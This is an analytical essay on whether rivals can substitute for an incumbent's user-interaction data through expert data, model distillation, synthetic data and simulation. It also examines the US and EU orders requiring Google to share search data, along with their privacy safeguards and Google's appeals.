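A competitor needs a product that customers like as much as Google's or Cursor's, and it may be able to build one without their logs. Canon found another way to compete in copiers by making machines that needed little servicing. An entrant can also buy or collect similar records, train on the answers of the incumbent's model, or generate synthetic data.

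### Buying or collecting an equivalent

Paid experts can replace some of what users provide, and they can write a better answer where a user might only reject a bad one. In 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, covering tens of thousands of prompts. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The contractors also wrote the earliest prompts, because OpenAI had no users of such a model yet. Later prompts came mostly from customers trying out early versions, so OpenAI still relied on interaction data for many of its prompts.

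Hiring experts to write tasks is expensive for a start-up but affordable for a large company. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and needs three hours to write a task and a reliable way of checking the solution. Ten thousand tasks then cost $3 million. Any rival with the money can buy the same kind of data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes data supply as a low-margin business with few barriers to entry, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will serve Chinese labs much as American suppliers serve American ones. By Barney's argument, data that anyone can buy will rarely put a firm ahead, but it can help a follower catch up. However, experts don't know which problems customers bring, or which of two correct answers a particular customer would keep.

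Rivals can get some conversation records for free. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected in 2023 from a demonstration site and Chatbot Arena. The Allen Institute for AI gathered about a million more for WildChat by offering people a free chatbot running on OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. Both datasets are small compared with a popular product's traffic. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had started one conversation a week, ChatGPT would have collected a million in about 20 minutes.

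Many of the answers in the two public sets came from models that are now several generations old, though the users' requests are less outdated. Neither set records whether a programmer accepted a suggestion or kept the code.

A company can also pay for its own logs by giving a product away, as the Allen Institute did. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives a rough cost for search engines. A third of the people who accepted $10 to try Bing kept using it after the payments stopped, so each user who stayed cost about $30, and a million would cost about $30 million. A chatbot company would also have to pay for the computing behind every free conversation. For an entrant with patient investors, this spending corresponds to the loss-making early period in Hagiu and Wright's model.

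### Copying the finished model

An incumbent may guard its records closely, but it has to let customers use the model it trained on them. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* distinguishes the original technique from today's looser meaning. In the original, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

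L = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. For a given teacher, L is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose a shopping assistant has learned from thousands of customers that people who buy a tent then buy a sleeping bag 60% of the time, a stove 30% and a lamp 10%. Each purchase record shows only one of these items, so a rival would need hundreds of records to estimate the percentages. If the rival instead trains its own model (the student) on the probabilities the assistant (the teacher) outputs, the student gets all three figures at once, without any customer data.

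Companies that sell access to a model usually return its text without the full set of probabilities behind each word, so most developers who train another model to imitate it now use its written answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this a form of synthetic data. Trade-secret law doesn't stop a rival from learning from a product this way, so OpenAI and Anthropic rely on terms of service that restrict using their models' output to train competing models.

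An early test suggested that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, was a poor way to match that model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, largely ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the training did not improve the models and sometimes made them worse. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the raters often missed the errors.

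Copying one narrow skill worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, and a model trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. The researchers concluded that a firm with a strong enough base model could use imitation to avoid paying people to write fine-tuning examples.

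Entrants can now meet that condition more easily, because strong open base models exist. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on one. Newer teachers also write out their reasoning, which gives the student more to learn from than a bare answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports what happened when researchers trained a small open model with three billion parameters on such reasoning:

| What the student trained on | School maths problems solved | Competition maths problems solved |
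|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from a Gemini model | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from a Claude model | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from a GPT model | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the final answers alone did little for school maths, so most of that gain came from the reasoning. On competition problems the reasoning added at most five points, possibly because the student model was too small to use it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares student models of different sizes trained on the output of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

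Distillation is also cheap. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. The largest cost is the computing needed to build and train a student model big enough to benefit.

### How much of China's progress came from distillation?

Chinese AI companies have provided the largest test of distillation, though the evidence comes mostly from parties to a dispute. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy and said it considerably shortened development and reduced its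 cost.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless. It argues that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes borrowing in the other direction, with well-known American developers building products on Chinese open models. This is a weak parallel to the alleged distillation, because the owners of open models publish them for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict what competitors may do with their output.

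The two sides also disagree about how much distillation achieved. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official thinks it is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The article also describes a study in which Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples in two languages. This shows that the method is in use, but not how much it contributes to a leading model.

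*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for US models, cites the largest figures for distillation. They come from Anthropic, which attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese firms. SCSP also charts the gap between the two countries' best models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If the agencies are right, distillation continued throughout 2025, so it did not steadily close the gap. But the gap might have grown more without distillation, and SCSP accepts that "convergence does not establish causation".

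Epoch AI's analysis, the closest to an independent estimate, weakly suggests that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation saves a factor of three, a company with a tenth of a rival's computing power would still be about threefold behind. Distillation would then be a large part of the explanation, but the engineering that the Chinese insiders described could also account for much of it.

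Even a precise figure would not show how easily a rival can copy the benefit of user data, because the American labs' models reflect computing power and paid experts as well as customers' feedback. A student model trained on their outputs learns from the combined result.

### How incumbents can limit distillation

The owner of a teacher model can make copying harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better safeguards helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to one person familiar with the matter. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a model wrote good reasoning and then rewrote it to be less useful for training. Students trained on the rewritten text did worse, but asking the teacher to write reasoning that was bad for training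 had almost no effect. A company can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, though it then gives up revenue and interaction data from everyone else.

These measures can slow a rival down but probably cannot stop it for long, because it can switch to another teacher model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that strong open models can now serve as teachers, so student models don't need Claude or GPT. Interconnected expects the loss of distillation to be a temporary setback for Chinese labs. It would hurt independent labs most, since large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have their own extensive usage or video data.

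The gap between open and closed models roughly shows how quickly followers catch up by all methods combined. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. In one example from *How far behind are open models?*, DeepSeek's R1 reached a performance threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Measuring the gap this way may overstate closed models' lead, because benchmarks usually test more closed models, which gives them more chances of a lucky score. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of each AI generation has halved from one generation to the next.

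Abbott argues that if data advantages were decisive, the gap between leading models and their followers would widen or at least hold steady. It narrowed from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks in the year or so before February 2025. But a steady four-month lead can still be worth a lot in a market where customers want the best model.

Some of what a company learns from its users never appears in the answers its product gives other people. A rival that questions Claude learns nothing about the notes Claude keeps on another customer, so distillation does little to help it match a product that adapts to each user. Distillation also cannot reproduce a training loop like the one behind Cursor's Tab, which needs people to accept or reject the newest model's suggestions. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls distillation helpful but "not a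 panacea". He expects closed labs to pull ahead on work that people do with AI agents, possibly by training directly on users' feedback. This is a forecast, and companies have so far published only modest gains from such training.

### Games and tests that mark themselves

Some synthetic data can be generated without a person or another model to learn from. A classic example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind, Google's AI lab, announced in 2017. An earlier version of AlphaGo had learned from records of human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and played against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations. It used the finished games to train its neural network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the winner, which made later searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million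 games, it beat the earlier version 100 games to 0.

In a second comparison, more relevant to interaction data, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting the moves of human professionals, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in playing strength within a day. Records of what people do are the best training for predicting people, but not necessarily for winning at Go, where the rules determine the winner.

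Synthetic data can replace interaction data when a computer can check or simulate the right answer. It is a much poorer replacement when the aim is to learn what particular people want or do.

Programming is the most valuable example of the first kind. Composer 2.5 learned partly from tasks in which it had to rebuild deleted features, and existing tests checked the results. This approach replaces users with computing power, which may exchange one barrier for another because the richest labs can run the most reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that a lab cannot get all its reasoning ability from a teacher model and probably has to build training environments and run large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

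Checks can also come from another model. In 2023 researchers at Google trained one model to summarise text using people's judgments and another using a language model's judgments. Raters preferred the model trained on people's judgments to the starting model 73% of the time, and the one trained on AI judgments 71% of the time. The AI judgments cost less than a tenth as much. But the AI judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested often missed what individual users had noticed.

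Simulated users are useful before release because they can expose faults, such as a checkout page that crashes when someone changes the delivery address twice. But they behave as their designer expects people to behave, so they are unlikely to reveal a preference that nobody has thought of.

### Model collapse

Models can also get worse over successive generations if each one learns only from the previous one's output. Shumailov and colleagues described this in *Nature* in 2024 as model collapse. Rare material disappears first, and the models gradually represent the real world less accurately.

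The cause is partly sampling. If one record in a thousand concerns an unusual problem, and each new model trains on a thousand records generated by the last one, the chance that none of them mentions the problem is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. The next model would then have no examples of the problem to learn from, so its own output would omit the problem too. Even if each model reproduces the frequencies in its data perfectly, the chance that the problem has vanished after five generations is about 73%.

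New real data can bring the rare cases back. If 500 of the thousand records in each round are new and real, the unusual problem has about a 39% chance of reappearing in each round, even if it disappeared in earlier ones. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) cites a statistical study by Seddik and colleagues, who found that a model trained only on synthetic data always collapses, but that mixing in real data can prevent this.

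AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games without model collapse, because the rules determined the correct result of every game. Tests can provide a similar check on generated code. Model collapse is therefore mainly a risk where nothing checks the output, which includes most data about people's tastes and habits. An entrant that relies on such data needs some real records, though it may need fewer than the incumbent has. Records of rare cases matter most because model collapse removes those cases first, and an incumbent with many users has more of them.

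### Simulated driving and real miles

Driving is a mixed case. A computer can simulate how a car brakes on a wet road, but it also has to predict what other drivers, cyclists and children will do.

Tesla learns from its customers' driving, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, relies heavily on simulation. By late 2025, Tesla's customers had driven several billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software, which requires a driver to supervise it. Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025. Around 2021, Waymo reported more than 20 billion simulated miles, about a thousand times as many as it had driven on public roads by then.

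Simulation is attractive because the most important events are rare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so at the human rate Waymo's driverless cars would have encountered only one or two fatal crashes. An engineer can take a recording of a child stopping at the kerb and create versions in which the child runs into the road, a second earlier or later, at dusk or in rain. A fleet as large as Tesla's records more of these situations directly.

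Through 2025, Waymo was ahead of Tesla in driverless service, although it had collected millions of real miles and Tesla had collected billions. Waymo carried paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, while Tesla's small robotaxi service in Austin kept an employee in the car and began to offer some rides without one only in January 2026. Tesla's extra miles were evidently not enough to put it first. The comparison does not prove that simulation can replace real driving, because Waymo started years earlier, uses costlier sensors and detailed maps, and builds its simulations from its own recordings. Its experience is some evidence that an entrant needs less real data than the market leader has, but not that it needs none.

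### Data about people

Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argued that synthetic data would weaken companies whose power depends on collected data. Cofone and colleagues, legal scholars who approach synthetic data from privacy and competition law, responded that they think this depends on "ground-truth assumptions", meaning what the maker of the data already believes about how the world works. When those assumptions are reliable, as with gravity or the rules of Go, simulated data can be as good as real data. When they are wrong, the data will be misleading, however much of it there is.

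A system that Amazon built to rank job applicants illustrates the problem with simulated data. It was trained on résumés mostly from men, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's activities. Amazon could have tried adding simulated résumés of successful women. But to write them, it would have needed to know which experiences predict that a woman will do well in the job, which is what it was building the system to find out. A company that wants to simulate its customers' choices has the same problem. Simulated data may also go out of date without anyone noticing, because the assumptions behind it stay fixed while people change.

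Takeovers suggest that companies see the same limit. Cofone and colleagues argue that companies seem to have pursued many data-driven mergers, such as Google's purchase of DoubleClick and Facebook's of Instagram, to get a different kind of data or data about different people. They doubt that Google or Facebook could have synthesized such data from its own records. Both purchases also included customers and a business, so the prices don't measure the value of the data alone.

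Protein folding is one of a few cases that fit the rule less well. Cofone and colleagues use it as an example of simulation from known principles. Scientists took more than fifty years to map about 100,000 protein structures, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted more than 180 million within a few years. But they also note that AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had already made public. AlphaFold therefore resembles Myriad's competitors, who shared data through ClinVar, at least as much as it resembles AlphaGo Zero. Each protein has a correct answer, but nobody could compute enough of these answers from the laws of physics alone.

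In Google's experiment with summaries, the aim was to please people, yet an AI judge did almost as well as human judges. The AI had probably already learned from public text what most readers want from a summary. Modern language models have a great deal of this general knowledge about people, and an entrant can rent one. An incumbent's interaction data may therefore have a cheap substitute for general tastes, but the substitute is much weaker for specific preferences, like the conversational Hindi that Amazon's editors favoured.

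### When the incumbent uses the same methods

A new source of data does little to help an entrant catch up if the incumbent benefits from it just as much. Cofone and colleagues expect that smaller companies will rarely catch up by adding synthetic records to a small dataset. The incumbent can do the same, and its synthetic records will probably be better because its real records cover more unusual cases.

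The effect of using data more efficiently depends heavily on the method. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, describe two kinds. One acts like giving every firm the same amount of extra data, c, so the quality a firm gets from its own data, d, rises from f(d) to f(d + c). The other makes each record more informative, so quality rises to f(a × d), where a is greater than 1.

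The Bing learning curve shows how these differ. Suppose a leader has 8 million records of a query and a follower has 1 million. The figures for the new methods are made up:

| What changes | Leader's effective data | Follower's effective data | Gap in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 million | 1 million | 1.2 points |
| Both add the same 6 million records | 14 million | 7 million | 0.4 points |
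| Both learn ten times as much from each record | 80 million | 10 million | 1.2 points |
| The leader learns ten times as much from each record, the follower five times | 80 million | 5 million | 1.6 points |

Public conversation sets, open teacher models and simulators belong in the second row because both firms can use them, regardless of the records they already hold, and the follower benefits most. A better training algorithm belongs in the third row and leaves the gap unchanged. Synthetic records that each firm derives from its own logs may belong in the fourth row, and would widen the gap, if Cofone and colleagues are right about the incumbent's advantage.

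The gap in profit can also widen when the gap in quality does not. Tucker and colleagues note that a 5% rise in users' engagement is worth more to a firm with more users. Hagiu and Wright's point about products that gain most of their value late in learning also applies. If a self-driving car is worth little until it is reliable enough, a method that improves every firm's car equally could make only the leader's car reliable enough.

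## What happens when the data must be shared?

If a government orders an incumbent to hand over its records, an entrant does not need to copy or simulate them. Authorities in the United States and the European Union have ordered Google to share search data with its competitors, and Google is fighting both orders in court. How much Google would lose depends on which records it has to share, how old they are, and what competitors are allowed to do with them.

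### The American order

In September 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" certain data from its index of web pages and certain records of how people use its results. Some of these records come from Glue, a Google system that logs queries and what users did next. Competitors pay only the marginal cost of supplying the data, according to PPC Land. The judgment lasts six years. Google had asked for three, and the federal and state governments that sued it had asked for up to ten.

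The court ordered Google to share less data than the governments wanted, because it limited the datasets to fit what Google had done wrong. It also excluded advertising data. But Google must sell its search results and search ads to qualified competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they develop their own technology.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December explains who qualifies to receive Google's data. A company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete with Google. It must also requalify every year. The governments suing Google called this requirement red tape, but the court agreed with Google that a company might otherwise win approval, drop its plans and keep using the data. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI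 to requalify without trouble. OpenAI is eligible because the court included AI products that answer questions on a wide range of topics, to prevent Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

Google and the governments still disagree about how to carry out the order. Google has told the court that the governments want measures that go beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have also appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly verdict (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The governments want to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive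 conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

The governments' appeal may matter more for competition than data sharing. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, giving Bing all of Google's click and query data barely changed market shares, while default settings and users' knowledge of the alternatives had large effects.

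### Why Google's European offer found one customer

The European Union required data sharing through legislation rather than a lawsuit. The Digital Markets Act places special duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Since March 2024, it has required Google to offer other search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, after anonymising any personal data.

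Google responded with a licensing programme that delivered about 30 billion rows of data every quarter. By the time the European Commission wrote its decision in 2026, the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample. PPC Land describes the Commission's reasons in detail.

The biggest problem was Google's method of protecting privacy. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed 90 to 100% of unique queries, though only 30 to 40% of total searches. Competitors therefore got the popular queries, which small search engines already answer fairly well, and almost none of the rare ones. In the Cliqz study, rare queries were the ones where more data still improved the results.

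The data was also old, because Google released each quarter's records one quarter late. A search from the middle of a quarter was 4.5 months old when the licensee received it. At the 20% yearly loss of value in the earlier example, a record would lose only about 8% of its value in that time, but a record of a search about the previous week's election would be nearly useless by then. The missing rare queries were probably the more serious problem for most purposes.

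Google also gave clicks only as quarterly totals and locations only by country, and it excluded AI chatbots. A company with less than €500 million in European search revenue had to pay about €3.3 million for one full quarter, or €13 million for a year. Google based its prices on what others charged for comparable data. Its internal estimates, which used several methods, went as high as $20 to 25 billion in total.

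### The Commission's terms

On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do instead. Its decision neither finds that Google broke the law nor imposes a fine. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page lists the main terms, and PPC Land adds details from the decision.

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Unique queries removed | 90 to 100% | 10 to 20% |
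| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, in daily batches |
| User behaviour | Click totals for a quarter | Individual searches, with clicks, scrolling and viewing times |
| Location | Country | Region, if enough people there share the same language and device type |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years for each company |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | The extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |
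| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer search |

Recipients may use the data to improve their search services, including the part of a chatbot that finds web pages to support its answers. They may not use it for advertising, train the general-purpose language model behind the chatbot on it, or systematically copy Google's results. Recipients can keep each record for 13 months, the same period that Google's NavBoost system uses.

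The order covers searches on Google's website and app, including those with AI-written answers. The Commission considers Gemini, Google's chatbot, another way of using Google Search, but has put off deciding how Google should share Gemini's data. For now, competitors will therefore learn little about how people use Gemini, the product that competes most directly with theirs.

The Commission also settled a dispute over advertisements. Google must report that users clicked an advertisement, but it can leave out the advertiser's web address. The Commission required this because omitting these clicks could make the data misleading. Suppose that 70% of people who search for "odm" click an advertisement about hockey, 10% click an ordinary hockey result, and 20% click a result about manufacturers. A competitor that saw only the clicks on ordinary results would wrongly conclude that most people mean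 manufacturers. In the American case, the court did not require Google to share advertising data because the governments had offered too little evidence that sharing it would increase competition.

To qualify for access, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* points out that these conditions exclude a technically excellent start-up with little money. The Commission accepts that some genuine entrants will not qualify. It suggests that companies with access may help smaller search engines grow by supplying them with better results.

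Even a company that qualifies will not get Google's algorithms, users' accounts or their search histories. Under the Commission's terms, competitors can improve their products through across-user learning, but only Google keeps what it has learned about each individual.

### The conflict between anonymity and usefulness

The searches that help competitors most are also the hardest to anonymise. Between 80 and 90% of the distinct queries that Google receives worldwide over 13 months are each entered by only one person. Sharing only queries that several people have typed will therefore exclude most distinct queries, including much of the data that a small search engine lacks.

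The Commission's solution was to check the parts of a query instead of the whole. Google's software looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and splits the rest into single words. A query passes if more than 50 signed-in users in Europe have used each of these parts in the past 13 months and the query is not unusually long. For example, few people have typed "bus from dundrum to red cow", but many have used each of its words, so a competitor would probably receive it. A query that contains a private person's full name would usually fail.

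Google proposed replacing each rare query with the closest common one. In the Commission's example, this turned the query above into "dundrum to red cow". Google's software rated the two as 97% similar, but the replacement doesn't show that the person wanted a bus. A search engine would lose details like this, which it needs to learn how to interpret queries.

A separate rule protects information about the person searching. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched on the same day with the same combination of language, location and type of device, though not necessarily for the same thing. If only 600 people in a region searched in Polish on a tablet, for example, Google has to replace the region with the country. If the group is still smaller than 1,000, Google must delete the records. The Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

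Google also has to break up each person's search history. In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs with users' names replaced by numbers. Journalists identified one user from her combined searches, which included searches for numb fingers, a local landscaper and a surname. The Commission therefore lets Google link at most three queries from one person, and only when they are closely related, such as a misspelled query and its correction. This limits what competitors can learn from how people rephrase their searches.

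Records that are hard to link to a person can sometimes still be linked, so the Commission added contracts and audits. Recipients must keep the data in a separate system, must not combine it with their own records or try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before they receive any data. Google argues that European privacy law requires full anonymisation before the data leaves its hands, and that a contract cannot repair a privacy failure. The Commission replies that the duty to anonymise concerns the person who searched. Ordinary privacy law still protects the personal data of anyone named in a query, such as a footballer.

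### Can anyone identify the searchers?

In April 2026 Google told journalists that its security team had taken less than two hours to link queries in the proposed dataset to named people, in some cases along with details such as a pregnancy. The Commission disputes what this showed. Google used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power over at least two months, and its team faced none of the security controls that the contracts require. The Commission also says that Google selected its examples carefully and did not show that an attacker could find a particular person or identify many people at once.

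The Commission's own tests have limits too. Two outside experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person. When the queries were on similar topics, the chance of grouping them correctly was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000, and for unrelated queries it was close to guessing. But in another part of the study, they manually reviewed only the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. They also reported a success rate of 20% for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect its findings.

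After the April draft, the Commission raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 users, limited linked searches to three and dropped precise times. Wolters Kluwer considers these real improvements but still doubts whether the data meets the standard of European privacy law. The check on words did not change, so a query made only of common words can still describe exactly one person, such as someone with an unusual job in a small town. Nobody has yet tested the final dataset with the audits and contracts in place, so the remaining risk is hard to judge.

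Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties during the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. DuckDuckGo, which has called the Commission's privacy protections robust, would be able to use the data.

### Google's appeal

Google challenged the decision before the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026). Google's senior director of competition, Oliver Bethell, said that people ask Google about medical worries and close relationships, and that sharing these queries without adequate safeguards "would cause irreversible harm to user privacy". Google also objects that users would not know about or consent to the sharing (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

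Google executive Nick Fox adds that queries become vulnerable to hackers once they leave Google's data centres, and that most of the companies receiving them will not be European (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The first point is reasonable, because every additional copy is another target. The second is relevant to the Commission's hope of giving Europeans more choice, but not to privacy. Microsoft and OpenAI are better placed than most European companies to use billions of records.

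The Commission says its measures contain robust safeguards. DuckDuckGo says the only thing an appeal buys Google "is time". A delay could help Google considerably, since the Commission's timetable requires it to set its final price by January 2027 and start sharing the data. *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (The News International, 2026) reports that Google has also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime. Companies that break the Digital Markets Act can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue.

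The price rules give Google another reason to go slowly. A company whose patents are needed for a technical standard earns more when more firms buy licences, so regulators mostly worry that it will charge too much. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google will earn almost nothing from licensing and stands to lose customers, so it has more reason than a patent owner to delay or to make the data less useful. Competitors also get no temporary access while Google sets its price. The laboratories that pooled their gene variants had a reason to share, because each one received everyone else's data in return.

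### An experiment with a leader's data

The data-sharing orders are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The closest experiment, which Lei, Chen and Sen report in *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms*, instead took a leader's data away from a smaller company that was already using it.

The company showed its users search suggestions as they typed, including some from the market leader's autocomplete. In an experiment with more than two million users over 108 days, it stopped showing the leader's suggestions to some users. Clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6%, but the loss shrank by about half over time as the company's own records partly made up for the missing suggestions.

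The result suggests that the leader's data was useful to a smaller competitor, whose own data could not fully replace it within 108 days. But the effect was modest and shrank, so this part of the leader's advantage was not very hard to rebuild. A company with only a few thousand users would probably have recovered more slowly because it would have had fewer records to learn from.

Autocomplete is also only one part of a search engine. A bad suggestion makes the user type a few more characters, but a bad page of results can send them to another site. The experiment therefore does not show how much a company like Cliqz would gain from access to clicks on rare queries, which is the benefit the Commission most wants to provide.

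### Why an entrant might wait for the data

A sharing requirement can also change how companies compete before any data is shared. Hagiu and Wright find that an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to compete for customers, which can leave customers worse off.

The earlier worked example, in which the entrant's standalone product is better by 6, shows how this can happen. Without sharing, the entrant starts with a product worth 24 less to customers than the incumbent's and sells it at a loss for three periods. It loses 39.8 in today's money, then earns profits worth 43.7. In every period, customers do as well as if they could buy the incumbent's product at cost.

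Now suppose a law will give the entrant all the incumbent's data after three periods. The entrant can earn the 43.7 without first losing the 39.8, so it waits. With no rival willing to sell at a loss, the incumbent can charge 24 above cost for three periods. Customers lose 65.0 in today's money compared with having no law. From the fourth period on, the law leaves them no better or worse off.

The three groups fare very differently:

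| Effect of sharing after three periods, in today's money | Entrant better by 6 | Entrant no better |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | −65.0 | +218.7 |
| Entrant | +39.8 | 0 |
| Incumbent | +65.0 | −218.7 |

In the second column, the entrant's standalone product is only as good as the incumbent's. Without sharing, the entrant would never enter the market, and the incumbent would charge 30 above cost forever. Sharing makes the two companies' products equally good from the fourth period, which pushes the price down to cost. Customers lose nothing before then, because the incumbent had no serious competition to begin with.

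Sharing therefore helps customers most when the incumbent's lead is so large that nobody is trying to overcome it. It can hurt them when an entrant was about to challenge the incumbent anyway. Society gains 39.8 even in the first column, because people no longer use an untrained product for three periods. But the companies keep that gain and also take some of the customers' money.

All the harm comes from the wait for the data. If the entrant in the first column received the data immediately, it would win the market immediately, and customers would be just as well off as without the law. A six-month delay between the Commission's decision and the first data is therefore less worrying than several years of appeals, during which companies might hold back in the hope of getting Google's records.

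Unlike the market in the example, search is free, so the same entrant could not offer discounts and would never win without the data. This makes the case for sharing stronger in search than in markets where entrants can cut prices. But search companies can still compete for users in other ways, such as paying browser makers to be the default or paying people to try a new product. An entrant that expects to get Google's data may spend less on both until the data arrives.

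The Commission's terms partly guard against this kind of waiting. Recipients must show auditors credible plans to develop their own search technology, and the Commission presents the minimum seven-day delay and the five-year limit as further reasons to do so. A search engine that relied only on shared records would have no data about an earthquake or an election on the day it happened, and it would lose its supply after five years. The autocomplete experiment suggests that a company that builds up its own data in the meantime can make up for some of that loss.

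### Will the incumbent still collect the data?

Google argues that competitors could use the records to imitate the output of its algorithms and profit from its investment without paying for it. A company that expects to share whatever it learns may also invest less in learning. The Commission replies that Google keeps its algorithms and shares only part of its data, so it still has a strong incentive to innovate.

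A sharing requirement discourages data collection more when the data is expensive to collect. Google gets queries and clicks as a by-product of running its search engine, and it would keep recording them because it needs them to rank results and sell advertising. But Myriad offered free tests to patients' relatives to find out what rare variants do, and an order to hand over the results at cost would have given it less reason to pay for those tests. The Commission's price rules account for collection costs by letting Google charge more if it can show that its own use of the data does not cover them.

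Sharing data could even make an incumbent invest more, which is partly why Prüfer and Schottmüller propose it. A competitor with the same data has a reason to keep improving, and so does a leader that would otherwise have no competitor.

Most companies that rely on interaction data are unlikely to face a similar order. The American court acted because Google had broken antitrust law, and the European duty applies only to gatekeepers. But if the flywheel worked as described and made a company's data that valuable, regulators would be more likely to target the company.
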